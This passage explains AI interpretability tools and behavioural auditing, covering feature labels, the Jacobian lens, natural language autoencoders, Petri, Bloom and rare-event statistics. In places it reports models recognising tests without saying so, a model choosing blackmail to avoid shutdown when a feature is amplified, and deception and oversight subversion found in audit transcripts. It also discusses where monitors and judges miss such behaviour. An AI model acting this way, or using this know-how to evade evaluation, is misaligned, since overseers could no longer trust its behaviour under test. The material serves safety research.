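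The training produces directions without names. To label a feature, researchers search a body of text for the snippets where $f_i$ is highest. A person or a language model then writes a description that fits those snippets. Researchers may also list the output words that the feature promotes most directly.

Such a label describes the feature's strongest responses in one collection of text. Before SAEs came into wide use, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can mislead. The sentences that most strongly activated a BERT neuron could share an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another, so a label based on a single dataset would have seemed convincing but described only part of the neuron's behaviour.

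Even a label that accurately describes what activates a feature may be a poor guide to the feature's effect on the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of notes that the company asks readers to treat as preliminary, gives an example. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns features for reproducing what a model's layers compute. The researchers asked the model for the colour of grass in one word, and two features in similar layers were active on the same word of the prompt. The examples that activated each most strongly were about the colour green in computer code, and both features promoted words related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

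The two features differed in which later features they were connected to. The one that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". The other was connected to features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. The researchers therefore asked for the hexadecimal value of green and inhibited this second feature again. This time the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Someone who had tested the feature only on the grass question might have dismissed it as inactive.

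To rank these connections, the researchers calculate the weight between two features and adjust it for how often both are active together. They then tested whether this information helps to choose which feature to inhibit. They assembled ten groups of three to five features that looked alike, with only one in each group that changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic language model, ranked the candidates. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and random ordering would average 0.5:

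| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, the improvement from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1. A researcher can then run somewhat fewer interventions, but still needs them. The researchers deliberately chose features with similar descriptions, so the result from top examples alone is less damning than it looks and doesn't measure how often labels are misleading in general.

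Researchers also tried the method on a test in which an AI system could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally refuses. Of several features related to desperation, one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others seemed to concern talking about it. Amplifying that one feature made the model choose blackmail, and amplifying the others did not. This shows that the feature can cause blackmail when amplified. To show that it also does so in ordinary use, researchers would have to find cases where the model chooses blackmail without amplification and check whether inhibiting the feature stops it.

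### The Jacobian lens

A lens produces words directly, using the model's own method of choosing its output, whereas an SAE label depends on somebody interpreting examples. At each position in a text, a language model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, to score every word piece in its vocabulary. The older logit lens applies $W_U$ to an earlier layer's vector, as if all layers used the same coordinates. This works fairly well in late layers but worse in early ones.

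The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, first translates the earlier vector into the coordinates of the last layer. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case it records how a slight change in each number of the vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change each number of the final vector at the same or a later position $t'$. The researchers average these tables over positions and over a thousand prompts:

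$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

They then apply the result to a single activation:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The function "norm" rescales the vector as the model would, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The reading consists of the highest-scoring words. Once the researchers have $J_\ell$, each reading takes little computation.

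The lens relies on slopes, as attribution patching does, but it averages them over many prompts instead of using the slope for one. It therefore shows what an activation tends to make the model output across contexts. Suppose a direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in a quarter of contexts and has no effect in the rest. The lens assigns it the average effect, 0.5, in every context, including those where it does nothing. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) adds that the size of the slopes is concentrated in a minority of position pairs, mainly a position's effect on itself and effects at a few particular positions. The paper proposes building the lens from the largest slopes and treating the rest as noise.

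Gurnee and colleagues checked readings by changing them. One prompt asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own lens vector, the direction that the lens associates with it. If $V$ holds the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the researchers calculate how much of each the activation contains, $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$), and exchange the two amounts:

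$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\text{swap}(c) - c\big)$$

If $c$ was (3.0, 0.2), it becomes (0.2, 3.0), and everything else in the activation stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The researchers repeated the test on 50 prompts that need an unstated intermediate step. The swap produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because the vector for "ant" might already contain a little of "6", they also swapped the vectors for the answers themselves. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which suggests that the model had not yet computed the answer at that stage.

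Another experiment applied the same swap to different questions, such as a country's capital, language or continent. The swap produced the matching answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap. A strong reading is therefore a better candidate than a weak one, as a useful heuristic requires.

### Words in the lens without effects, and effects without words

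A concept can appear strongly in a model's internal states without affecting the task at hand. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in a particular language and asked different questions about them. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates whatever the question. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's internal states, the model named French as the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern held across eight passages. A researcher who saw "Spanish" in the lens during the continuation task and concluded that it determined the output language would therefore be wrong, even though the lens reading was accurate.

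The opposite error occurred with text broken into lines of about equal width. When the model continued such a passage, it broke its lines at roughly the right place, which requires information about their length. Yet no number words appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the model was asked for the line width, number words appeared in the lens at twenty positions, and the same swap changed its answer from "46" to "65". Over eleven passages, the model could use the width without any trace of it in the lens.

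Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to split what a probe finds into two parts. For 90 prompts with an unstated intermediate such as China, they built a probe by averaging activations from other prompts that imply China and subtracting the average over all the intermediates. They then separated the probe's direction into a part that 25 lens vectors could reproduce, which held roughly 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the lens part for another country's changed the answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the lens part at its original value. Most of the probe's direction therefore had little effect on the answer by itself.

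Some of the lens's limits come from its design. It has one vector per word piece, so a concept such as "prompt injection" can appear only as two separate entries. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how those concepts relate. In roughly the first third of the network the readings are mostly noise, and in the last few layers they become predictions of the next word. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists the restriction to single word pieces and certain layers. Even at suitable layers, Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found readings they could not interpret.

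These gaps matter most when researchers treat finding nothing as evidence. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) examines whether a model accepts a false statement in its prompt or has only learned to go along with it. The researchers counted words related to falsity in the lens while the model wrote its answer, and found no sign that the model treated the statement as false. This provides evidence beyond the model's behaviour, which would look the same in either case. But the model may represent the falsehood in a form that the lens cannot detect, as with line width. The result would be stronger evidence if the same lens listed such words when the model plainly rejected a statement.

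Researchers can also fix their choices before they look at the results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) measures how well the total probability of chosen groups of words separates cases where a specially trained model shows a behaviour from cases where it does not. The paper takes its range of layers from earlier work by Gurnee and colleagues, so nobody could pick layers to fit the new labels. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens for flagging transcripts for review, but do not claim that monitoring it would catch every sophisticated plan.

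### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in free text, whereas SAEs and lenses express it through a fixed list of features or words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word's usual input and generates a few hundred words of text. The reconstructor produces an estimate of the activation from that text alone.

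If $z$ is the text and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

$$\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts like those that gave the best reconstructions.

This objective does not require readable English. In early experiments without suitable initial training, some verbalizers began to write garbled text even as their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries persisted through later training.

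After this preparation, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and with the finished NLAs they explained 60% to 80%. The explanations also became more useful for predicting known facts about the text and the model's behaviour, though the score on one classification test rose only from 83% to 86%. Since the reconstructions still miss at least a fifth of the variance, an explanation that doesn't mention a topic is weak evidence that the topic is absent from the activation.

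### Why an accurate reconstruction can come from false sentences

The score applies to the text as a whole. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a sentence from an NLA can hold enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, directions to "the white house beside the oak" can lead a visitor to the right door even if the tree is a beech.

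Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report many such errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. For a rhyming couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, it produced the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. An invented detail can help the reconstruction. Suppose the phrase "a Korean king" gives a reconstruction error of 0.30, while a king's name gives 0.25 because the reconstructor has learned to associate that name with similar activations. Training will then favour the name, whether or not the passage contains it.

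The objective can also fail to reward a true statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations of length 1, which point right, left, up and down. A text that truthfully rules out up and down leaves right and left. The average of those two is zero, as is the average of all four. The lowest possible expected error is $2 - 2\|\mu\|$, where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that remain possible. This error is 2 with or without the text, so the objective doesn't reward the verbalizer for halving the possibilities.

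One way to test a sentence is to delete it and measure how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones. But the difference was noisy within individual transcripts, and they call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this more directly on one released NLA, using the reconstructor to pick which of two texts gives a reconstruction closer to the real activation. It picked the activation's own explanation over explanations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it picked the original in only 60.2% of comparisons over 35 cases, about 1.5 standard errors above chance (standard error 6.7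 percentage points). A human reader would be at a further disadvantage because they cannot compare a text with the activation.

Denamganaï treated the NLA's own explanation as correct, although it may already contain errors, so the test measures how well the judge notices an additional error. Rewording the explanations without changing their meaning made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is evidence against the NLA's two parts communicating through a private code.

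Lek and colleagues measured how many claims have support in the original text. They studied four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One language model, which saw only an explanation, had to pick the text's real continuation from ten options. A separate judge compared each claim in the explanation with the text:

| Model under study | Correct continuations | Unsupported or contradicted claims |
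|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The explanations therefore identified the text very well, but most of their individual claims lacked support. Some of the claims counted as unsupported in the last column could still be true of the activation, because the judge saw only the text and could mark a correct claim about what the model was about to write as unsupported. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) sets up a cleaner check. It fills in fixed story and marketplace templates, so researchers know exactly what each activation contains and need no judge.

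The two groups found different effects of further training on invented claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected the rate of these claims to fall, but it stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs for three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved. They report correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between reconstruction and an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Any two quantities that rise during the same training run will tend to correlate, so these correlations do not show that better reconstruction causes more invention. Their alternative training method, which rewards information about the whole range of possible activations, kept much of the gain in usefulness with fewer unsupported claims, so usefulness and unsupported claims need not increase together.

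### Does the text come from the activation at all?

A verbalizer is a capable language model, so it could infer what text the model under study is processing and write plausible remarks about that text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers evidence that this does not fully explain the verbalizer's output. Researchers gave identical prompts to copies of one base model, each trained to hint at a different secret word. A verbalizer for the original base model produced different answers for three of these copies. Since the prompts were the same, the differences must have come from the activations.

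A description can contain the right word by chance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports descriptions of how a model's activations changed after extra training around a particular word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models trained around other words. If it appeared in 80% of the descriptions of the model trained around "book", seeing it would only double the odds that "book" was the trained word. Most other words rarely appeared in descriptions of models trained around a different word, so they would be much stronger evidence.

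Activation oracles, which Karvonen and colleagues developed, answer questions about an activation instead of writing an open-ended description. This is convenient when a researcher knows what to look for, such as what language the text is in or whether the model has recognised a test. But researchers have to train the oracle on activations for which they already know the answers, and it has to generalise from those to new questions. The oracle trained for *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* scored between 84.1% and 92.5% on three kinds of classification that it had not seen in training, where guessing would give 50%.

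The question itself can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions raised or lowered their oracles' scores by up to 10%. When asked why a model had responded as it did to a query about electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated story about memorable brand names. The team regards a theme that appears in an unprompted NLA explanation as stronger evidence than agreement with a researcher's suggestion. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a compromise in which one model describes the activation without being given the question, and another answers the question from that description. Researchers can then read the description to see what the answer is based on.

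### Readings of evaluation awareness

NLAs attracted attention mainly for what they suggested about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, and it may not mention the test in its answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that NLA explanations for Claude showed signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, although Claude never put any such awareness into words. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and less than 1% for real conversations with users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

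To get such figures, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and produced an explanation for each token. Another model graded the explanations, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if the grader judged that any of the 50 explanations showed awareness. On 186 explanations that two of the researchers graded by hand, the automatic grader agreed with them 97% of the time.

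The percentages depend heavily on the choice of 50 tokens per transcript. If each explanation had an independent 0.35% chance of a positive grade, about 16% of transcripts would count as aware. With 100 tokens per transcript, about 30% would. The figures therefore don't measure how often the model had recognised a test, and the researchers say they should be used only to compare evaluations or conditions.

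The comparison with real use is more informative because both sides went through the same procedure. Even so, a verbalizer may respond to text that looks like a test when the model hasn't concluded that it is being tested. The procedure flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of its coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The grader was told to separate direct references to a test from descriptions of a task's format, but the researchers found this distinction difficult to make.

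The researchers tried to change the model's awareness in two ways. First, they added a direction associated with evaluation to the activations. This raised the readings on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction lowered them. The result confirms that the verbalizer responds to the direction, but it is weaker evidence about the model's judgement, because the researchers had altered the activations that the verbalizer described. Second, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The readings fell or stayed the same every time, though several differences were within noise.

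The procedure also misses cases. In a blackmail test, Opus 4.6 voiced suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The 50-token sample often missed the short stretch where the model mentioned the test, and explanations of neighbouring tokens showed no awareness either. A low NLA reading therefore does not establish that a model believed a test scenario was real.

### Corroborating a theme

Anthropic's rule is to read NLA explanations for themes rather than single claims, and to seek support from independent methods before fully trusting them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a claim that recurs over several tokens, because they found that recurring claims about the text were more often true. They could check accuracy only for claims about the text, since the transcript doesn't show whether a claim about the model's reasoning is true. A verbalizer could also repeat the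 same mistake at every token.

The researchers' best-corroborated case involved an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, which mentioned vodka, the NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. They suspected faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not, and they later found such examples. The NLA had supplied a hypothesis specific enough to check. To establish that these examples caused the behaviour, researchers would still have to train the model without them and see whether the language switching stopped.

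In another case, a calculation tool returned a deliberately wrong answer, 492, and the model reported the correct one, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect an output, also suggested this. The agreement is useful because the two methods work differently. But the graph is an estimate too, and a direct intervention on the stored answer would be stronger evidence.

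An NLA can also help design an intervention. The researchers edited an explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. In the explanation for the rabbit couplet, they changed the planned rhyme to "mouse", and the model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time. Since the edit contained the word "mouse", it might simply have made that word more likely everywhere.

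A further experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, without telling the model which number to give. Odd answers were more common after this edit than after a random change to the activation, which supports the claim that the reward information influenced the answer in that setting. However, the original behaviour varied with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

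## How do evaluators search for rare behaviour, and what does an empty search show?

Evaluators can also look for a property without examining the model's internals, by giving it inputs and observing what it does. A transcript in which a model deceives its user is easier to interpret than a feature label, but such transcripts may be very rare. A model that has 5 million conversations a day and deceives the user in one of every 100,000 would do so about 50 times a day. An evaluator who read 500 of those 5 million conversations at random would almost certainly find no deception. Evaluators therefore steer their test conversations towards situations where they expect the behaviour.

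### Seeds, an auditor and a judge

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that automates most of this work. Researchers write a seed, a short description of a situation for the model under test (the target). In one seed, the target gives financial advice and comes across a notice that the company will update it the next day to favour high-risk investments for every client. A second model, the auditor, turns the seed into a conversation. It writes the target's instructions, plays the user, and makes up the results whenever the target opens a file or uses a tool. A third model, the judge, scores the finished transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.

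Each part narrows the search. The seeds limit it to situations that somebody thought worth testing. The auditor follows up on promising responses, and if the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier turn and try something else. The judge's scores determine which transcripts a person reads first.

Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and judge, which produced 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. The transcripts included deception, attempts to subvert oversight, and cooperation with harmful requests. But each auditor ran each seed only once per target. If a seed triggers a behaviour in 1% of conversations, there is a 95% chance that the behaviour won't appear in any of the five.

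The auditor took a lot of tuning. Some early versions gave up after one refusal, and others pushed the target so hard that the resulting behaviour was of little interest. Anthropic also found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so the search still depends heavily on what people think to write. Version 2.0 added 70 seeds, and Anthropic later handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists over 170 seeds, 38 dimensions and conversations of up to 30 turns. Anthropic says Petri has been part of its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

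The judge makes errors too. When the same judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. One of the five judges, o4-mini, consistently scored transcripts as less misaligned than the others did. GPT-5 scored three OpenAI targets, including itself, more leniently than other judges did. A reader will notice if a judge flags a harmless transcript, but probably nobody will read a transcript that contains the behaviour and gets a low score. Anthropic therefore recommends that researchers also read a representative sample of transcripts by hand.

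### Training a model to do the searching

Petri instructs an existing model to search, whereas Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one to do so in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*. Their investigator receives a response and writes a single prompt that should make the target model produce it. Finding such a prompt is hard, but getting the response to a given prompt takes only one run. They therefore ran the target model on many ordinary prompts, recorded the responses, and trained the investigator to predict each prompt from its response.

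After this stage the investigator writes prompts on the right topic, but many of them don't work. In the next stage it writes several prompts for each response, and training favours those that make the response more probable. The investigator then tends to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence. To find other strategies, the researchers trained further investigators with a penalty for prompts that the earlier ones would have written:

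$$r(x, y) = \log p_m(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{\text{earlier}}(x \mid y)$$

Here $p_m(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $p_{\text{earlier}}(x \mid y)$ is the probability that the earlier investigators would write $x$ when searching for $y$. Suppose two prompts are equally likely to produce $y$, but the earlier investigators would write the first with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.001. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, the reward is 2.3 higher for the second prompt.

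When a behaviour can take many forms, a verifier model checks whether the response fits a description of it. In one test, the investigator searched for prompts that would make Llama-3.1 8B support 3,600 false claims based on common misconceptions. It succeeded for 85% of the claims, counting the best of 25 prompts for each. For unusual behaviours drawn from a psychiatric manual, it succeeded for 81%. The later training stages added only a few points, since the reverse training alone had reached 82% and 76%.

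These percentages measure how often the search succeeds, which can be far higher than the rate at which a single prompt works. If each of 25 prompts had an independent 7.3% chance of working, at least one would work 85% of the time. The percentages also depend on the verifier, which in these tests was the same model as the target. Li and colleagues present one prompt as eliciting a false claim about vampires. The prompt is a dramatic first-person account of turning into a vampire, and the target continued in the same style. The verifier can count this continuation as support for the claim that vampire bites create vampires, but a human reader might see only a story.

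### Counting a behaviour that somebody has already found

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a companion tool to Petri, which researchers use for exploration. Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. One agent studies a description of the behaviour, and another writes scenarios to elicit it. A third plays the user and any tools, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

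When people scored 40 of the transcripts by hand, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the best judge's. Agreement was closest for very low and very high scores, which matters most for a threshold. But an elicitation rate of 18% applies only to the scenarios that Bloom wrote to elicit the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use could be much lower.

The choice of models inside the tool also affects the results. Gupta and colleagues varied how much reasoning the evaluator did when testing for self-preferential bias, a model's tendency to favour itself when it should judge neutrally. Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased of four Claude models, but the ranking of the other three changed. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later version, generates both the seeds and the judging dimensions from a description of the behaviour and runs them through Petri.

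### What a single transcript can prove

Somebody has to check that a transcript really shows the behaviour before it can count as proof that the behaviour occurs. Reading the transcript settles many judge errors, and running the scenario again shows whether the behaviour recurs. But by default, Petri's auditor makes up new files, user messages and tool results on each run. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes two runs of "the same" scenario hard to compare. If the behaviour doesn't appear in a second run, it may be rare, or the auditor may have changed the detail that triggered it. It is better to keep the conversation fixed up to the crucial turn and sample the target's next response many times.

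Even when evaluators can reproduce a transcript, it may reveal little about the model's motives. The UK's AI Security Institute gives the example of a model that deletes important material. The model may have received conflicting instructions or misunderstood the task, without working against anyone. The institute also reports critics' objection that researchers find such behaviour by deliberately looking for it, so its prevalence "in the wild" remains unclear.

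Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing show how a scenario can mislead evaluators. Using Petri, researchers placed models inside fictional companies and let them discover evidence of wrongdoing. Several models tried to report it to outsiders. The researchers then removed the wrongdoing. In one scenario, the company was discharging clean water into the ocean, and the documents described this as safe, though some messages urged secrecy. Models still sometimes tried to blow the whistle, but less often. The transcripts are evidence that models attempted disclosure, but they weaken the explanation that the models were responding to harm. Anthropic suspects the models were partly playing a role in what looked like a story.

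### Failed attacks that researchers mistook for robustness

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the behaviour may be absent or the search may have missed it. Researchers learned this from adversarial examples, which are images changed just enough to make a network misclassify them, but so slightly that a person barely notices. To find one, an attacker calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error, changes the pixels in the direction that increases it, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. By 2018, many researchers had proposed defences that these attacks failed to break.

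*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine of these defences, all from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied mainly on making the gradients useless. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits on image changes that the defences' designers had set.

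Suppose a defence rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest tenth. Changing a pixel from 0.430 to 0.431 has no effect, since both round to 0.4. The gradient is therefore zero, so it gives the attacker no direction to follow. But a change from 0.44 to 0.46 moves the rounded value from 0.4 to 0.5, and many such changes together can alter the classification. Attribution patching misses saturated attention heads for the same reason.

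The solution takes advantage of the fact that the rounded image $g(x)$ is close to the original. The attacker keeps the rounding when running the network $f$, but ignores it when calculating the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The result is approximate, but over many steps it leads to working adversarial examples. Other defences changed the image at random, which made each gradient unreliable, so the researchers averaged the gradient over many random changes.

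Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. If the attacker may change the image without limit, every attack should succeed, since a picture of a cat could become a picture of a dog. An attack that still fails is at fault. Another sign is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses, and a third is that attackers do better without access to the network's internals than with it. A search can pass all these checks and still miss something. The researchers point out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. They did not overturn the claims for the other two defences. That result is also an empty search, though the researchers had just got past seven other defences.

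Searches that use language models can fail in a similar way. Gupta and colleagues instructed a model to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, then had several models run Bloom's scenarios on it. It scored about six points higher than a normal model on the ten-point scale when most of them ran the scenarios, but only one point higher when GPT-5 did. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5 might have wrongly concluded that the behaviour was nearly absent. More effort can also change the result. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator agent working alone found a planted goal 13% of the time, while many agents that pooled their findings found it 42% of the time.

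### What 3,000 clean runs rule out

If the runs are a random sample, an empty result does support a numerical claim, such as the limit of about 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 clean prompts. To derive that limit, let $p$ be the probability that one run shows the behaviour. The probability that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. As $p$ increases, a clean result becomes less likely, and the 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which its probability falls to 5%:

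$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 clean runs, the limit is 0.0998%, or about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would produce about 10,000 events in 10 million uses. The true number may instead be zero, and evaluators can't tell which from 3,000 clean runs.

Evaluators would need about 30 million clean runs to bring the limit down to one expected event in 10 million uses. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, where plain sampling takes too much computation. For a limit of 1 in a billion, the same formula gives 3 billion clean runs.

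This calculation assumes that the judge catches every event. If it catches only a share $s$ of them, a run produces a detected event with probability $sp$, and the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{s\,n}$$

A judge that catches 60% of cases raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.17%, or nearly 17,000 events in 10 million uses. Evaluators also have to estimate $s$, the share of cases the judge catches. The correlations reported for Petri and Bloom don't provide it, so evaluators would need transcripts known to contain the behaviour. If the judge caught 12 of 20 such transcripts, $s$ could plausibly be as low as 36%, which would put the limit near 0.28%.

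The runs must also be independent. Suppose evaluators write 300 scenarios and run each ten times. If the scenario alone decides whether the behaviour appears, they have only 300 independent observations, and the limit is 1%. Usually, repeated runs of a scenario are partly independent. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each and found that some consistently elicited the behaviour, some consistently did not, and those with middling average scores varied from run to run.

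### Why a guided search finds more and bounds nothing

The formula also needs runs drawn at random from the conversations that the claim is about. Suppose that 10% of a model's real conversations involve conflicting instructions, and that it fails in 5% of these and never in any others. Its overall failure rate is 0.5%. Compare three ways of spending 3,000 runs:

| Choice of conversations | Expected failures |
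|---|---|
| At random | 15 |
| Only those with conflicting instructions | 150 |
| Only those without | 0 |

An evaluator whose heuristic points to conflicting instructions finds failures in 5% of runs, ten times as many as random sampling finds. That figure overestimates the rate in ordinary use, which is 0.5%. If the heuristic instead points to conversations without conflicting instructions, all 3,000 runs are clean, and the formula gives an upper limit of 0.1%, a fifth of the true rate. That limit is valid for conversations without conflicting instructions, but not for the ones the evaluator never sampled.

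*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) makes the same objection to searches for extreme failures, which show where and how a model fails but not how probable the failure is. It instead estimates the probability that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution will cause severe resource consumption. Across twelve models, the estimates varied substantially with both the model and the distribution, so a failure rate means little without a stated prompt distribution.

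An evaluator can focus a search on the conversations most likely to produce failures and still estimate the overall failure rate, by correcting for the oversampling. In the example, the evaluator who tests only conversations with conflicting instructions samples them ten times as often as they occur. Counting each failure as a tenth of a failure reduces the total from 150 to 15, and 15 in 3,000 gives the correct rate of 0.5%. This works here only because the other conversations never fail. In practice, the evaluator must sample those too and know how common each kind is.

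Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply this idea within a response. As the model writes, their method uses the model's internal states to repeatedly shift computation towards the partial responses that seem most likely to end in the rare event. It corrects for this shift when estimating the event's probability under normal sampling. Petri offers no such correction, because nobody knows how often the scenarios its auditor invents would occur in real use.

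### Forecasting failures from near misses

The zero-event formula gives the same result for a clean run whether or not the model came close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the near misses. For each query, they measure an elicitation probability, the chance that a response shows the behaviour. A query may produce a refusal in every trial and still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. The researchers often calculate this probability from those the model assigns to the words of one specified harmful answer. Otherwise, they sample many responses and count how many show the behaviour.

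They then study how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. They convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives three possible shapes for the far end of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, then at the far end

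$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it to queries that are too rare to have appeared. With this rule, whenever the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor. Suppose the top query in 100 has a probability of $10^{-6}$ and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes that it continues to do so:

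| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
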